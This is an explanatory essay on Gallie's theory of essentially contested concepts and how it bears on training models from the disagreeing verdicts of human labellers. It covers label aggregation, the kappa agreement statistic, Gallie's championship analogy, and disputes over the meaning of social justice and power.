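# Essentially contested concepts and learning values from disagreeing judges

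## What a machine would have to learn from judges who disagree

A good deal of software now labels text, pictures and conduct with evaluative words such as *offensive*, *harmful* and *unfair*. To build it, developers collect human verdicts on thousands of examples and train a model, a program with adjustable internal numbers, to reproduce them. This works well where people agree, but they often disagree over a word like *fair*. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that competent speakers will dispute their proper use without end. If Gallie was right about fairness or harm, it is unclear what a model has learned from people's verdicts on them, or whether there was anything definite to learn.

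### Labels and targets

Here, a *judge* is any person whose verdicts serve as data (called an annotator, rater or labeller in research papers). A *label* is one judge's verdict on one item. In training, the model receives an item, such as a one-sentence account of something a landlord did, and outputs a probability for each possible label, perhaps 0.6 for "unfair" and 0.4 for "fair". A formula called the loss compares that output with the developers' recorded answer and gives a larger number the further apart they are. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. After many thousands of such steps, the developers test the model on new items and count its errors.

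An error is always relative to a *target*, the thing that the model should get right. Researchers usually call the recorded answers "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is the product of choices that could have gone otherwise. One of their examples is a much-used collection of mushroom records with two labels, edible and poisonous. Its makers labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility poisonous as a precaution and did not record which ones. A model that correctly called one of these mushrooms edible would still be marked wrong.

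When several judges have labelled the same item, developers commonly want a rule that combines their labels into one. Any such rule is called *aggregation*, and the most common is the majority vote. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) attributes the dominance of majority voting to convention, because annotation platforms produced one label per item and later software followed the same practice.

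### Five targets for one item

Suppose a landlord has had the same tenant for twenty years and raises the rent to the market rate. Of 100 judges who read about it, 70 call the increase unfair and 30 call it fair. A model might have to get at least five things right here.

The item may have a *hidden correct answer*, which nobody observes directly and for which each verdict is evidence. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces this approach to a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the hidden answers and each judge's error rates together from the verdicts. On this view, either the 70 judges who called the rent unfair are wrong or the other 30 are, and which is more likely depends on the judges' reliability. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and every judge is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The odds in favour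 of "unfair" are then (0.6/0.4) to the power of 40, or about eleven million to one. If instead the 70 are right 55 percent of the time and the 30 are right 80 percent of the time, the odds are overwhelmingly against "unfair". Because the model assumes one correct answer, it implies that someone has erred whenever judges disagree. The independence assumption is also doubtful for fairness, since people who share a moral outlook will disagree with the rest on the same items. And without an answer key, the model rates judges as reliable largely because they agree with other judges on other items, so a consistent moral minority can look like careless workers.

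Learning the *majority verdict* requires none of this. If more judges call the rent unfair than fair, the target is "unfair", and the machine's only possible error is to output "fair". The majority cannot be mistaken by this standard, and a vote of 51 to 49 gives the same target as a vote of 100 to 0. If 100 landlords were the judges, the target might flip, even though the rent is the same.

Developers could also keep the judges' shares, called the *label distribution*, and train the model to output 70 percent and 30 percent. The standard loss for a single recorded label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that label, and it shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. With the shares as the target, the loss becomes −(0.7 ln *p* + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "unfair", and it is smallest at *p* = 0.7. A model that outputs 0.99 for "unfair" has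 a loss of 0.01 against the majority verdict, lower than the 0.36 for a model that outputs 0.70. When the target is the distribution, the 0.70 model has the lower loss, 0.61 compared with 1.39. Switching targets takes a single line of code, according to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*. For testing, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes research competitions that score a model by its distance from the judges' shares. One such measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute gaps, which gives 0.58 for the 0.99 model and zero for the 0.70 model.

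The distribution leaves out who the 30 were. They might be the same 30 people on every question about property or a different 30 each time, and the shares would look alike. A model whose target is *each judge's own pattern of verdicts* takes both the judge and the item as input, and it makes one error for every judge whose verdict it gets wrong. By this measure, a model that outputs "unfair" for everybody makes 30 errors on the rent item, though it makes none when scored against the majority verdict. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method from Gordon and colleagues that counts only a judge's stable opinion as that judge's ground truth, since people waver. Perspectivists, who hold that developers should keep and model differing labels instead of merging them, favor targets that preserve the split.

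All four of these targets are derived from the judges' verdicts. Someone who thinks that *unfair* has a *best-justified use*, the one that the strongest reasons support, holds the model to a standard that no tally of verdicts supplies. By that standard, a verdict that the best reasons do not support is an error, even if 100 judges share it unanimously. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, note that in a well-functioning legal system, whoever finds a violation must be able to give reasons that tie the finding to the rules. Labels rarely come with reasons, so a developer who wants this target has to write the reasons down first. People who disagree about the rent will probably disagree about the reasons too.

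### Why the thirty parted from the seventy

The choice among these targets depends a good deal on where the split came from.

Some disagreement may come from mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or pressing the wrong key. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that judges gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. One way to catch mistakes is to have judges review their own labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same judges reviewed all 1,933 explanations without names attached and stood by 88.6 percent of their own. Removing the labels they rejected raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (discussed below), from 0.35 to 0.50, but the average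 item still had 1.5 different labels. Mistakes therefore explained part of the disagreement, though it is hard to say how much they explain elsewhere, because these pairs came from a collection on which earlier judges had already disagreed. Some of the rejected labels may also have been changes of mind, since each judge had by then read everyone else's reasons.

Judges can also disagree because of *ambiguity*. The sentence about the landlord does not mention whether the tenant had any warning, and judges who make different assumptions about this will answer differently. The question can be ambiguous too, since "unfair" might mean against the rules or merely shabby. To show how much the question matters, Balagopalan and colleagues wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments, and collected labels on 2,000 items for each. Some participants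 said only whether certain features were present (is this dog large?), and the researchers used their answers to work out whether the item broke the code. Others saw the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. The share of judges whose answers indicated a violation differed between the two conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. On average, people were more willing to report the features than to say that an item broke the code. Supplying the missing fact or making the question precise can, at least in principle, resolve ambiguity.

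No added fact will settle a difference of *standards*. One judge thinks a rent is fair if anyone else would pay it, while another thinks that twenty years of paying on time earns a tenant some protection. They can agree on everything that happened and on what the question means, and still give opposite labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 judges. When asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, pairs of judges agreed on average 73.9 percent of the time. Judges given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7 percent of the time, and those given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5 percent of the time, no more than the first group. The 93.7 percent doesn't show that judges shared a view of what is hateful, because they were applying the guidelines'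 standards instead of their own.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express the distinction between slips and differences of standards in symbols. On the traditional view, item *j* has one true label, μ<sub>j</sub>, and every departure from it is error. On the alternative, judge *i* has their own truth, μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, where δ<sub>ij</sub> is that judge's stable departure from the shared reading. A slip is a label that differs from the judge's own μ<sub>ij</sub>, and a difference of standards is a nonzero δ<sub>ij</sub>. Chew and colleagues applied both definitions of error to the same labels, on the sentence pairs of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, and got opposite results. When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items. When it meant a label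 that the same judge later rejected, they had only 0.68 times the odds. The evidence is a little circular, since Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels, and there were only four judges.

### How much agreement is there?

Knowing how much judges disagree is useful before asking why. *Raw agreement*, the share of items on which two judges give the same label, can be very misleading. In the textbook example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, two observers agree on 68 percent of cases, exactly the rate expected if their ratings were unrelated.

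*Chance-corrected agreement* subtracts what guessing would produce. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>),

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is raw agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement to expect if each judge handed out yeses and noes at their usual rate but without looking at the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

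Two judges look at 100 photographs and say whether each contains a bird. They both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and split on 20, with each judge saying yes to 10 of those. Raw agreement is 0.80. Each judge says yes half the time, so by chance they would both say yes to a quarter of the photographs and both say no to another quarter, for a chance agreement (*P*<sub>e</sub>) of 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

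Now suppose two judges label 100 online posts as hateful or not. Both say yes to 5 and no to 85. They disagree on the other 10, with each judge saying yes to 5 of them. Raw agreement is 0.90, higher than for the birds. But each judge says yes only a tenth of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

These cases are invented, but the effect also appears in real data, where it is stronger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the animals should breed. Kowalska and colleagues then changed the proportion of yeses to noes but kept the number of disagreements the same.

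| Two judges rating | Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in photographs (invented) | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Hateful posts (invented) | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Dogs' eyes, real data | 52 | 1 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Dogs' eyes, rebalanced | 27 | 26 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Kappa depends on both the difficulty of the word and the mix of items, so a lower kappa for a moral word than for a perceptual one does not by itself show that the moral word is more disputed. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) contrasts "Does this image contain a bird?", where a single true label makes sense, with "Is this comment toxic?", where it often does not. The kappas of 0.60 for birds and 0.44 for hatefulness seem to fit that contrast, but the judges of hatefulness agreed on more items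 than the judges of birds did, and much of the gap comes from the rarity of hateful posts in the sample. The judges still often disagreed about which posts were hateful: of the 15 posts that at least one judge called hateful, both did so for only 5, against 40 out of 60 for the birds. A fair comparison needs similar mixes of items, or separate agreement figures for the yeses and the noes.

Changing the formula does not remove the problem. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to many judges, and Krippendorff's alpha, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also handles missing labels and graded scales. Gwet's AC1 is steadier when one label dominates. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" is always a model of how judges would behave without real agreement, so a new coefficient brings a new model. James (2026) also warns in *Counting on Consensus* that scores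 from different measures are not always comparable.

Labels for contested words can also contain a pattern worth learning when judges agree no more often than chance. Suppose 70 out of 100 judges call each item in a collection unfair, as with the rent increase. Two judges picked at random agree on about 58 percent of the items, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so Fleiss' kappa is roughly zero. A model could still learn that a stable 70 percent of this public calls each item unfair, even though a kappa this low is usually taken to mean that the labels are worthless.

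A kappa near zero can therefore come from carelessness, vague questions, or two settled moral outlooks. Researchers already suspect this last kind of disagreement in their own field. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2023), for example, counts "understanding language" among the "essentially contested constructs" that they try to measure. For each case from here on, the question is what disagreement remains after careless errors are removed and the items and questions are clear, and whether it still leaves a target that a model could hit or miss.

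## Gallie's argument that some concepts are disputed without end

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two remarks about a picture. If one person calls it an oil painting and another objects that the paint is tempera, they agree on what the words mean and can settle the dispute by examining the paint. But if one calls it a work of art and the other objects, they may be unable to settle the dispute by any inspection, because they disagree about what makes anything a work of art.

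Philosophers had two stock explanations for disputes that never end. One was that the parties' interests or tastes clash and their arguments are rationalizations. The other was that disputes among philosophers were caused by some deep intellectual temptation. Gallie accepted that both explanations fit some disputes. But he thought that the parties sustained other disputes with "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", even though no argument could resolve them. By his definition, essentially contested concepts inevitably involve their users in disputes of this kind.

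### A championship with no scores

To show how such a dispute could work, Gallie invents a sporting championship. The game resembles skittles, and the players only bowl. Each team has its own style, with one concentrating on speed and another on direction. There are no points or referees, though a team presumably needs a minimum number of successes to compete for the title. The title goes to the team that plays best, and play never stops, so today's champions may lose it tomorrow.

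Every team has a core of loyal supporters. Other spectators switch sides, drawn by the quality of the play and, Gallie admits, by the noise the loyal supporters make. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest following is hailed by that following as "the champions". Supporters of the other teams can admit that it holds the title in effect and still insist that their own team is the true champion. They keep trying to convert others because they think their team plays best, not because they want to be in the majority. The teams are therefore competing both for the title and over what should earn it.

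A machine could learn which team the majority favours by comparing the size of the crowds. But the supporters already agree on those numbers, so learning them would not settle the dispute over which team is the true champion.

### Seven conditions

Gallie draws seven conditions from the championship. Conditions I to V define an essentially contested concept. He adds VI and VII to distinguish such a concept from a merely confused one.

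| | Condition | In the championship |
|---|---|---|
| I | The concept credits people with a valued achievement. | "The champions" praises a team for playing best. |
| II | The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole. | Bowling combines speed, direction, height, swerve and spin. |
| III | People can, without absurdity, rank the parts in different orders of importance. | Some supporters prize speed above all, others direction. |
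| IV | The achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can foresee. | A team adapts its style to a slow alley or poor light. |
| V | Each party knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria. | Supporters defend their own team's claim and attack the rest. |
| VI | All parties accept the authority of an original exemplar. | Every team models its play on one admired team or tradition. |
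| VII | It is plausible that the rivalry sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible. | Each team has sharpened its style to win over the others' supporters. |

In a footnote, Gallie sketches why he needs the first four conditions together. Given only II and III, people could describe the same facts in several ways, as a librarian can shelve books by size or by subject, and it would normally be absurd to insist that one way was correct. Once the thing described is an achievement (condition I), people have a reason to insist, because the description affects what others will admire. Experience might still lead everyone to agree on one ranking. Condition IV prevents this, because future circumstances may reveal unsuspected merits in any team's play. On a fast alley, the speed team's supporters can say that it has shown what speed bowling really is, and on a slow one they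 can marvel at "what speed can do when everything seems against it". Gallie does not prove the argument, and says only that he suspects no purely factual concept meets conditions II, III and IV. Later critics have doubted this.

Condition V separates contested concepts from words that people merely happen to use differently. People use a contested concept "both aggressively and defensively", in Gallie's phrase, against rivals they know about. Judges who label items alone may never meet anyone who disagrees with them. Their labels could split 70 to 30 whether or not they had considered the other side's criteria, so a label distribution cannot show that a word meets this condition. This fits the distinction Pennanen (2021) draws in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length commentary on Gallie's paper, between those of the seven conditions that concern a concept's meaning and those that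 concern what people do with it in a dispute.

### Are they all playing the same game?

A critic could accept conditions I to V and still say that the supporters are confused. One team might be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, in which case the dispute would end if each aim had its own name. Supporters who call their team the champions must believe that it is beating the others at the same game, but Gallie sees that this doesn't answer the critic, because the supporters could be wrong.

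Gallie's better answer is that the teams share an exemplar. They are contesting one championship if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of a single admired team, or of a succession of teams, that they all accept as the way to play. That play combined speed, direction and the rest, so its admirers could emphasize different qualities and disagree about how to carry it on. They also couldn't end the argument by copying it exactly, because following an exemplar means doing the most that new circumstances allow.

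Bowker and Atkinson, in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, find this pattern in medical education. An older account of professionalism stresses detachment, autonomy and self-regulation, and a newer one stresses collaboration, transparency and accountability to society. Supporters of both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor. On this reading, neither side has a fact wrong, but they give different weight to the parts of what they admire.

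A shared ancestor explains why the parties are arguing about one thing, but not why they should go on arguing. Gallie uses condition VII to explain that. The speed team and the direction team would hardly have become so good if they had not been trying to win supporters from each other. This justifies everyone's continued use of "the champions", but not any one team's claim to the title. Gallie compares this rivalry with competition between scientific hypotheses. He notes, however, that scientists share general methods for choosing between hypotheses and that most theories eventually suffer a "knock-out", which never happens to a contested concept.

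Gallie heavily qualifies this defence. Rivalry might wreck the activity that the concept is used to praise, or do too much harm, as it would if a sport impoverished its players and supporters or split them into savage political factions. So the case for keeping a disputed word in common use depends partly on the history of the dispute.

### The Christian life, art and democracy

Gallie concedes that none of his four real examples, which include social justice, fits the conditions exactly. "A Christian life" comes closest. The phrase praises a complex achievement, believers stress different parts of it, and the exemplar is not in doubt. It is less clear that the phrase meets condition V. Christianity has had a dominant church and dissenting sects in most places, but Gallie says the other conditions only make such division extremely likely and do not entail it. That is weaker than the "inevitably"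 in his definition. He adds that a religion can never shed its history, which suggests that the dispute is permanent because of both Christianity's past and the concept's structure.

Art meets the defining conditions more easily. At different times critics have stressed the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition in which the artist works, and the communication between artist and audience. Nobody can predict which new form will next count as art. A shared exemplar is harder to establish, because artistic traditions have often developed independently. Gallie replies that in any intelligent discussion it is fairly easy to see which tradition the speakers have in mind. That may be so, but if two critics have different traditions in mind, they do not share an exemplar, and the charge of confusion applies again.

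Gallie uses "democracy" to mean a set of political aspirations that center on a demand for more equality. He lists three things that people put first: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, equal access to political leadership for all citizens, and citizens' active participation at every level. He thinks elections are one feature of democracy among several and not a requirement, because a very equal and participatory society might have a government that responds to popular opinion without competing parties. He expects Western readers to object. Those who still think elections are indispensable disagree with him about what democracy requires, and not only about the relative importance of its features.

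Democracy's exemplar is a long, vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many different movements trace their inspiration to the French Revolution. Gallie leaves condition VII undecided, declining to predict whether competition over the word will develop that tradition or only inflame conflicts between nations. By his own rules, then, he has not finished showing that democracy is a contested concept rather than a confused one.

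### A reasonable change of sides

Gallie rejects the charge that people in such a dispute are not really reasoning because no argument can resolve it. One version of the charge holds that an argument is rational only if it could, in the long run, win everybody's agreement. Gallie replies that the ordinary tests of whether someone has justified a claim do not include this sophisticated demand, and that those who make it need to defend it. He gives more attention to a plainer version, which is that without a general principle for deciding which use of a concept is best, there seems to be no standard for assessing anyone's arguments.

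Gallie replies with an example in which one supporter changes sides. There is a speed team, a direction team, and a middle team whose style lies between theirs. One supporter of the middle team is wavering and already feels the appeal of the others. Then the speed team gives a remarkable performance, or one of its supporters makes a shrewd comment, and the waverer sees more fully how well that team is carrying on the exemplar's play, so he changes sides. The same performance does not convert the middle team's staunch supporters, but it shakes them a little, and they realize that their team must answer with something comparable. Even the direction team's supporters "sit up and take notice".

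So an argument can have force for people whom it fails to convert. Gallie concludes that the waverer's conversion is justifiable, given what he knew and his reasons for supporting the middle team, and is not just something a psychologist could have predicted. This lets Gallie distinguish respectable conversions from purely emotional or sinister ones. However, the waverer would not be justified in switching if he could withhold his support indefinitely, which Gallie thinks people often cannot do in life. A judge in a labelling task with an "unsure" button does not have to choose a side.

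The reply shows only that a change of mind can be reasonable from a particular starting point. Gallie grants that why speed attracts one group and direction another is a question for psychology and history, and that no logic justifies it. Pennanen adds that the account depends on the parties agreeing about which evidence is relevant, and that they can agree and still be wrong.

Gallie also asks what would happen if everyone accepted that disputes over these concepts have no end. He hopes that each side would come to see its rivals' uses as a permanent source of useful criticism, and that the level of argument would rise. But people who had argued only because they expected to win might give up on argument and turn on those who disagreed. Gallie answers that such people prefer a quick victory anyway. If his hopeful view is right, a majority vote that discards the minority's labels also deprives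 the majority of useful criticism.

### Weighing speed against direction

Condition III of Gallie's account, under which people may rank the same features differently, is the easiest part for a learning machine to use. The numbers here are made up for illustration, since Gallie gave none.

Suppose that only speed and direction matter, and that everyone agrees on each team's scores for them, from 0 to 10. Team A scores 9 for speed and 5 for direction, and team B scores 5 and 9. A supporter who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and direction a weight of 0.3 values A at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.8 and B at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2. A supporter with the weights reversed values A at 6.2 and B at 7.8. Neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic. A machine that learned the average of their weights, 0.5 and 0.5, would give both teams a 7, although each supporter thinks one team is better.

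Averaging can even overturn a majority. Suppose 70 supporters give speed a weight of 0.7 and direction 0.3, while 30 supporters reverse those weights. Team A faces team C, which scores 7 for speed and 8 for direction. The 70 prefer A, by 7.8 to 7.3, and the 30 prefer C, by 7.7 to 6.2. The averaged weights are 0.58 for speed and 0.42 for direction, so the machine would choose C, the minority's preference, by 7.42 to 7.32.

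A machine does better if it models each supporter separately. If one supporter prefers A to B, that supporter's weight on speed must be above 0.5. If the same supporter also prefers A to C, the weight must be above 0.6. Each such verdict can narrow the range, and in time the machine could predict the supporter's verdict on teams new to both of them. It could learn each supporter's weight this way even if their dispute never ended.

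Labels are more often a yes or no than a comparison, so they require a threshold. Pennanen describes a model of this kind with four features. One party gives the first feature 5 points and the others 3 each, while the other party gives the second feature 7 points and the others 2 each. Something with every feature except the second scores 11 with the first party and 6 with the second. If both require 8 points to apply the word, the first party applies it and the second doesn't. The parties may also set different thresholds, so two judges with identical weights can still give opposite labels. Pennanen considers the model too simple to capture everything Gallie meant, partly because people may dispute which features belong on the list, as they do with elections in the case of democracy.

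Written guidelines settle the list, the weights and the threshold by decision. Bowker and Atkinson say of medical examinations that any rubric captures a conception, one party's detailed account of the shared concept, rather than the concept itself. They still accept the use of rubrics, since somebody has to decide whether a trainee is competent. They advise examiners to state their working conception openly, keep it open to revision, and treat the pass mark as a commitment they can defend rather than a truth they have discovered. The advice also applies to labelling, because a model trained on the labels of judges who followed detailed guidelines, as one group did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, would learn the guidelines' conception.

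### The good husband

Gallie grants that some moral appraisals command universal assent. Moralists commonly cite saintly characters and acts of self-sacrifice to support the claim that "good" has a fundamental use on which no two rational people who share the facts will disagree. Gallie complains that such examples only "intensify the surrounding darkness", because we also use the word, just as morally, in phrases like "a good patriot" and "a good husband". When X says that a man was a good husband, Y replies that he was certainly faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his hand or his voice, "BUT". Gallie ends Y's reply there. Y does not dispute any of the man's virtues, but evidently thinks that they do not add up to a good husband.

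The saint corresponds to a bowling team that scores 9 on both features. That team beats one that scores 3 on both whatever weights a supporter uses, so everyone gives the same verdict, which reveals nothing about their weights. In Pennanen's model, too, something that has all four features in full gets the highest possible score from both parties, and differences in weight matter only when a feature is missing or partly present. A developer who discarded every item on which judges divided would therefore keep cases like the saint and lose cases like the husbands. A model trained on the remaining items might judge all of them correctly without having learned how anyone weighs sobriety against whatever Y found lacking.

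### No sure guide to the next verdict

If the weights stay fixed, as they have so far, even the wavering supporter's conversion is predictable. For example, the speed team might start with 8 for speed and 4 for direction, the middle team with 7 and 6, and the direction team with 3 and 8. The speed team might then raise its speed score to 9.

| Supporter | Weight on speed | Own team's lead over the speed team, before | After |
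|---|---|---|---|
| Middle team, wavering | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Middle team, staunch | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Direction team | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The waverer switches, the staunch supporter's margin halves, and the direction team's supporter hardly moves, much as Gallie describes. Nobody's weights have changed, so a machine given those weights and the new performance would have predicted the switch. But Gallie's description could also mean that the performance teaches the waverer to care more about speed. In that case, the machine could not rely on the waverer's old verdicts to predict the new ones.

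Gallie gives a general reason to expect this in a footnote to condition IV, which concerns change in unforeseeable circumstances. A contested concept, he writes, is "persistently vague", because one person's proper use of it today is "no sure guide" to that person's next use, which may be equally proper. This casts doubt on the target that seemed safest, each judge's own pattern of verdicts. On Gallie's view, a judge who weighs speed at 0.7 on a dry alley and at 0.4 on a wet one may have made no mistake either time. The method from Gordon and colleagues keeps only a judge's stable opinion, so it might treat such a change as inconsistency.

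The threat is easy to overstate, because "no sure guide" is weaker than "no guide" and a model that outputs probabilities does not need certainty. Near the end of the paper, Gallie also denies that words of praise are predictive, so to call someone a good poet because of poems already written is not to predict that they will write more good ones. But this concerns what the speaker claims about the poet, while a model trained on labels predicts what the speaker will say.

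Whether judges shift in this way is a question of fact. Pennanen reports Peter Ingram's argument that a whole society may contest a concept while each person or group in it uses the concept steadily, since people can disagree without any of them being uncertain. If Ingram is right, a machine could learn a separate and fairly durable pattern for each judge. Asking the same judges the same question twice would only partly test whether they shift, because the footnote is about new situations. A better test would use each judge's earlier verdicts to predict that judge's verdicts in circumstances the earlier items did not include.

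## Social justice and power: one disputed concept or several

Two people can give opposite answers without disagreeing when they mean different things by the same word. If one says there is a bank at the end of the road, meaning somewhere to cash a cheque, and the other says there isn't, meaning the side of a river, both can be right. A model trained on their labels would learn a blend of the answers to two questions. Gallie answered the charge that disputes over contested concepts rest on this kind of confusion by pointing to an exemplar that all sides share. He named none for social justice, so it is a good test of whether a disputed word stands for one concept or several.

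### Reward and provision

Gallie thought that popular use of "social justice" allowed only two descriptions, whereas art and democracy allowed any number. On the first description, a society is just when its arrangements give deserving individuals what they have earned. On the second, it is just when people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life. Gallie called the first liberal and the second socialist, but he believed that any morality worthy of the name contained both. The parable of the talents illustrates the first: a master rewards the servants who made his money grow and punishes the one who buried it. The parable of the vineyard illustrates the second, since the owner pays men who worked for an hour as much as those who worked all day. Parents also sometimes encourage children to show what they can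 do and sometimes to help the family.

Suppose Ana and Ben run a workshop that earned $1,000 this week. Ana produced $700 of it and Ben $300, and each needs $400 to live decently. A judge who thinks of justice as reward accepts only a split that gives Ana $700 and Ben $300. A judge who thinks of it as provision accepts any split that gives each worker at least $400. No split satisfies both judges, and a compromise that gives Ben $350, halfway between $300 and $400, is unjust by both standards.

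One way to find out whether the judges share a concept is to question them without using the disputed word. They will agree on whether each worker's pay matched their output and whether each worker has enough to live on. A developer could train a model to answer either question, and the judges would not dispute the target. But they would still disagree about how to divide the same $1,000, whereas in the case of the two banks, the speakers have nothing left to argue about once they have explained what they meant.

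Gallie saw that the split also creates a problem for a common way to test a duty, asking what any rational being would do in a similar situation. Many of our duties depend on which use of "social justice" we accept. If accepting the provision view counts as part of the situation, we learn only the trivial fact that people who share the view would act alike. If it doesn't count, the test gives no answer, because rational people with the other view would act differently. A developer who asks judges to answer as any reasonable person would faces the same problem.

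### Concept and conception

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it, which helps describe what Ana's and Ben's judges have in common. He thought that people with different conceptions of justice can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. This shared idea is the concept, and each conception specifies what counts as "arbitrary" and "proper". Both of the workshop's judges would object to paying Ben less because of his eye colour, but they disagree about whether his lower output is a good enough reason to leave him short of a decent living.

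Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who popularized the distinction between a concept and a conception, illustrated it with an instruction to his children not to treat others unfairly. He would have examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had not considered, and he would admit it if one of them convinced him that one of his examples was wrong. He would be giving them the concept of fairness and leaving them to work out a conception. If he told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would be giving them a conception. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to ask judges simply if something is unfair or to give them detailed guidelines.

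Without needing an exemplar, the distinction explains how two people can apply a word by different criteria and still contradict each other. It is less useful for showing that a particular word expresses a shared concept, because a sufficiently vague description can cover almost any set of uses. For example, a river bank and a savings bank both hold something in, but "bank" has a different meaning in each case. A better sign of a shared concept is that each side treats the other's reasons as relevant. The judge who favours reward may think Ben's rent is a weak reason for raising his pay, but will recognize it as the kind of reason that bears on justice.

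A concept can have several conceptions without all of them being equally good. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, notes that in Dworkin's theory, people who argue about the law assume that some conception beats its rivals and may settle how a legal question should be answered. For Dworkin, then, the single target is the best-justified use of the concept, and labels from judges who hold different conceptions would be evidence of it only to the extent that the judges' reasons were good.

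### Who has power in a factory town?

In *Power* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes called his own view of power "ineradicably evaluative" and essentially contested, and said in the next sentence that he would show it was superior to the alternatives. He developed it by criticizing two others. Robert Dahl and his fellow pluralists looked for power in open conflicts over decisions and attributed it to whoever prevailed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that people also exercise power by keeping grievances off the political agenda. Lukes added a third way, shaping what people believe and want so that they never have the grievance. He called the three views one-, two- and three-dimensional.

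He also discussed two theorists who started from a different idea of power. The sociologist Talcott Parsons defined power as the capacity to secure binding obligations in pursuit of collective goals, so a bare threat did not count. Hannah Arendt defined it as people's ability to act in concert, and contrasted it with violence and command. The table applies all five views to four invented events in a town with a smoky factory.

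| Is this an exercise of power? | Dahl | Bachrach and Baratz | Lukes, 1974 | Parsons | Arendt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner defeats a clean-air rule by threatening to close the factory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Residents complain about the smoke, but the owner's friends keep it off the council's agenda | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Residents do not complain, because the owner has persuaded them that smoke is harmless | No | No | Yes | No | No |
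| Residents agree on a compulsory levy for a flood wall that protects them all | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes seem to be disputing one concept. They all count the threat as an exercise of power, and Lukes stated their shared concept as follows: A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. They differ over what B's interests are and how an observer can detect them. But no event has the same answer in all five columns. The only core Lukes could find in all talk of power was that A affects B in a significant way, and the theorists disagree about almost everything that "significant" could mean.

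Lukes complained that Parsons defined coercion and exploitation out of the study of power. Lukes's own definition arguably does the same to the flood wall. When he reissued the book in 2005, he conceded that the definition was a mistake, because power is a capacity that someone may never exercise, and people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. He now described his original subject, domination, as only one kind of power. This suggests that part of the dispute was between two concepts, domination and the capacity to act together, and that using separate words for them would end that part. People would still disagree about whether the owner dominates residents who have no complaints.

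That third event is a problem for learning from judges. If the residents were the judges, they might all deny that the owner had any power over them, and a model would learn their unanimous verdict. On Lukes's view, their unanimity could itself be a result of the owner's power. He argued that treating the absence of grievance as genuine consensus rules out a manipulated consensus by definition. Nelson Polsby, one of the pluralists, objected that an analyst who may assign "real" interests to people who deny having them can dismiss any evidence as false consciousness, so that nothing could refute the analyst's claims. Lukes answered that claims about real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, for instance about what people would want if they could choose freely. On his view, a model still has one target to learn, but nobody can find it by polling the people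 concerned.

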